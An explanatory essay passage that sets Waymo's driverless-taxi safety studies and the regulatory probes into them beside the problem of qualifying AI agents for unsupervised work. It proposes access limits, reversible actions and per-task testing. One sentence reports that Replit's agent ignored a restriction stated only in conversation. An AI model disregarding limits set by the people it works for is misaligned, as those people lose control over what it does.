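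John Krafcik, then Waymo's chief executive, later gave a more alarming account. Arab News' *Google ditched autopilot driving feature after test user napped behind wheel* (2017) reports that test users slept, put on make-up and played with their phones at up to 56 mph. *Why Waymo Gave Up On Driver-Monitored Autopilot* (Crider and Shahan, 2020) describes Krafcik's presentation to German carmakers about a planned hands-free product for the autobahn. The company had recruited dozens of employees and warned that it would take the car away from anyone who stopped paying attention. It ended the project after a few weeks because drivers became "too comfortable, too quickly".

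None of these accounts includes figures for how many people stopped watching or for how long, and they all come from a company with driverless cars to promote. But the volunteers had more reason than most drivers to behave well, since they worked for the company that was filming them and had promised in writing to pay attention. The later month-long studies also recorded similar lapses.

### The safety record of driverless taxis

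The newest peer-reviewed figures come from *Do time of day and day of week matter*, a study by Scanlon, Kusano and other Waymo researchers. It covers 127 million miles without a human driver, up to September 2025. The comparison data come from 2023 police reports on human drivers in the counties around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin.

| Kind of crash | Waymo's rate compared with human drivers | 95% confidence interval |
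|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 82% lower | 77% to 88% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 86% lower | 80% to 93% |
| Serious or fatal injury | 90% lower | 78% to 100% |

Waymo's *Not All Miles are Equal* (2026) estimates that the company's cars were in 359 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have been, or about 80 instead of about 440.

Scanlon and colleagues adjusted the human crash rates to match where and when Waymo's taxis drove. The taxis do much of their driving late at night in dense areas, where crashes are more common. People who drove the same mix of miles would crash 1.4 to 1.7 times as often as the average driver, so comparing Waymo with the average driver would have made it look worse.

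IIHS researchers Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) reached a similar conclusion by a different method in *Rise of the machines*. They read the reports that companies must file about even tiny scrapes and judged that a reasonable person would have reported 64 of the crashes in Waymo's driverless operation to the police. Those crashes occurred over about 50 million miles, according to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), a rate of 1.3 per million miles, compared with 4.1 for human drivers. Waymo's rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix but only 35% lower in San Francisco, and it was 4% higher in Austin, where the taxis had driven few miles.

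The human figures include drunk and distracted drivers, so the gap would be narrower if Waymo were compared with sober, attentive ones. Nearly half of the Waymo cars in the 64 crashes had nobody inside to hurt, which lowers the injury rate. Newer vehicles don't seem to explain the result. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) cites a comparison of insurance claims over 25.3 million miles, in which Waymo had 86% fewer property-damage claims and 90% fewer injury claims than drivers of recent cars with modern safety aids. But these crash comparisons leave out freeways, and fatal crashes are still too rare to compare Waymo directly with human drivers.

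The figures also cover only one company, Waymo. Cruise, a rival owned by General Motors, ran driverless taxis until one dragged a pedestrian in 2023, and has since closed. Waymo's competitors don't publish their mileage, so nobody can calculate how often they crash. Waymo's record shows that a company can make cars safe enough to drive alone in certain places, but it doesn't show that removing the driver generally works.

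Crash rates can also miss a specific failing. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that in November 2026, US regulators began examining whether a recall had stopped Waymo's cars from passing stopped school buses. Most of the reported incidents happened after Waymo said it had fully installed the fix, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*. Waymo's recall filing mentioned no collisions, so these errors would not appear in a crash rate. Streetsblog's *Waymo Surpasses The Way-Too-Low Human Driver Safety Bar* (2026) makes the same complaint about taxis that park in bike lanes or block emergency vehicles.

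### Limits and qualification for agents

Waymo removed the driver from one area at a time. In an early application to run cars without a test driver, it cited 5 million miles on public roads, more than a billion simulated miles a year and thousands of tests, and limited the cars to a defined area. It had already run cars without a driver around Phoenix. When Waymo later added freeways, it let employees ride there before the public, according to Popular Science's *Waymo plans to put autonomous taxis on freeways ‘in the coming weeks’*.

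The simplest equivalent for an agent is to restrict what it can access. An agent that can read websites but has no payment card can't buy the wrong passes, even if it misunderstands the errand. Software has to enforce the restriction, since Replit's agent ignored one that was stated only in the conversation. The restriction prevents harmful actions but doesn't prevent wrong answers, so the agent can still get the total wrong, and the family may then buy the wrong passes themselves.

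Where an agent does need to act, the people it acts for can make more of its actions reversible. An email can sit in a drafts folder for an hour, and a booking can be refundable for a day. This gives people time to correct a mistake such as a hotel booked on the wrong date, if they notice it in time. It is little help with an error that surfaces at the end of the tax year.

A company could also test an agent on one type of task before letting it do that work unsupervised. Suppose the agent enters suppliers' invoices into the accounts. Staff would compare a random sample of its entries with the original invoices, and keep reviewing every entry until the error rate was low enough. They would have to check a new sample whenever the provider changed the model.

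The result would apply only to invoices, since a model that edits Python code well can still damage other kinds of document. Even within one kind of task, the average can hide a rare but serious fault, as it did with the school buses. The company would need separate tests for cases such as an invoice from a fraudster who has copied a real supplier's letterhead.

The limits on an agent's work are also harder to enforce than a line on a map. A car can determine its location and stay within Phoenix, but an agent has to recognise that an invoice is unusual before it can pass the invoice to a person. If it doesn't, it will be handling a kind of invoice the company didn't test it on, and nobody will know. No industry seems to have an agreed test for qualifying agents for a particular class of work.

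### Why there is no equivalent of a mile

Qualification worked for driverless taxis partly because researchers could count miles. Miles aren't all equally dangerous, but people drive billions of them on the same streets as the taxis, and the police record many of the crashes, so researchers could compare Waymo's driving with 222 billion miles of human driving.

Open-ended work has no standard unit like the mile, since one task might be a single sum and another might be translating a million lines of code. We also rarely have a human benchmark, because nobody records how often people make mistakes in everyday tasks such as calculations for a family aquarium.

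Scanlon and colleagues knew that a mile driven at 2 a.m. on a Saturday carries more risk than one driven on a weekday afternoon, and they had traffic data to correct for it. That kind of adjustment would be harder still for agents, because nobody has comparable data on which tasks are dangerous for them. People also give agents harder work as the agents improve, so the error rate per task could stay level even while the agents got much better.

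Even for cars, incident rates are easy to get wrong. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) calculates 1.67 incidents per million autonomous miles, but warns that the incidents come from several jurisdictions while the miles come only from California. The incidents also include near misses that no human driver would report.

Narrow, repetitive work comes closest to having a unit like the mile. One invoice is much like the next, a clerk can find the right answer in the original document, and the company may know how often its own staff made mistakes before it started using the agent. A request to find the best way to cut costs has none of these features, so the person making it can't rely on a record of similar tasks and still has to judge the answer.
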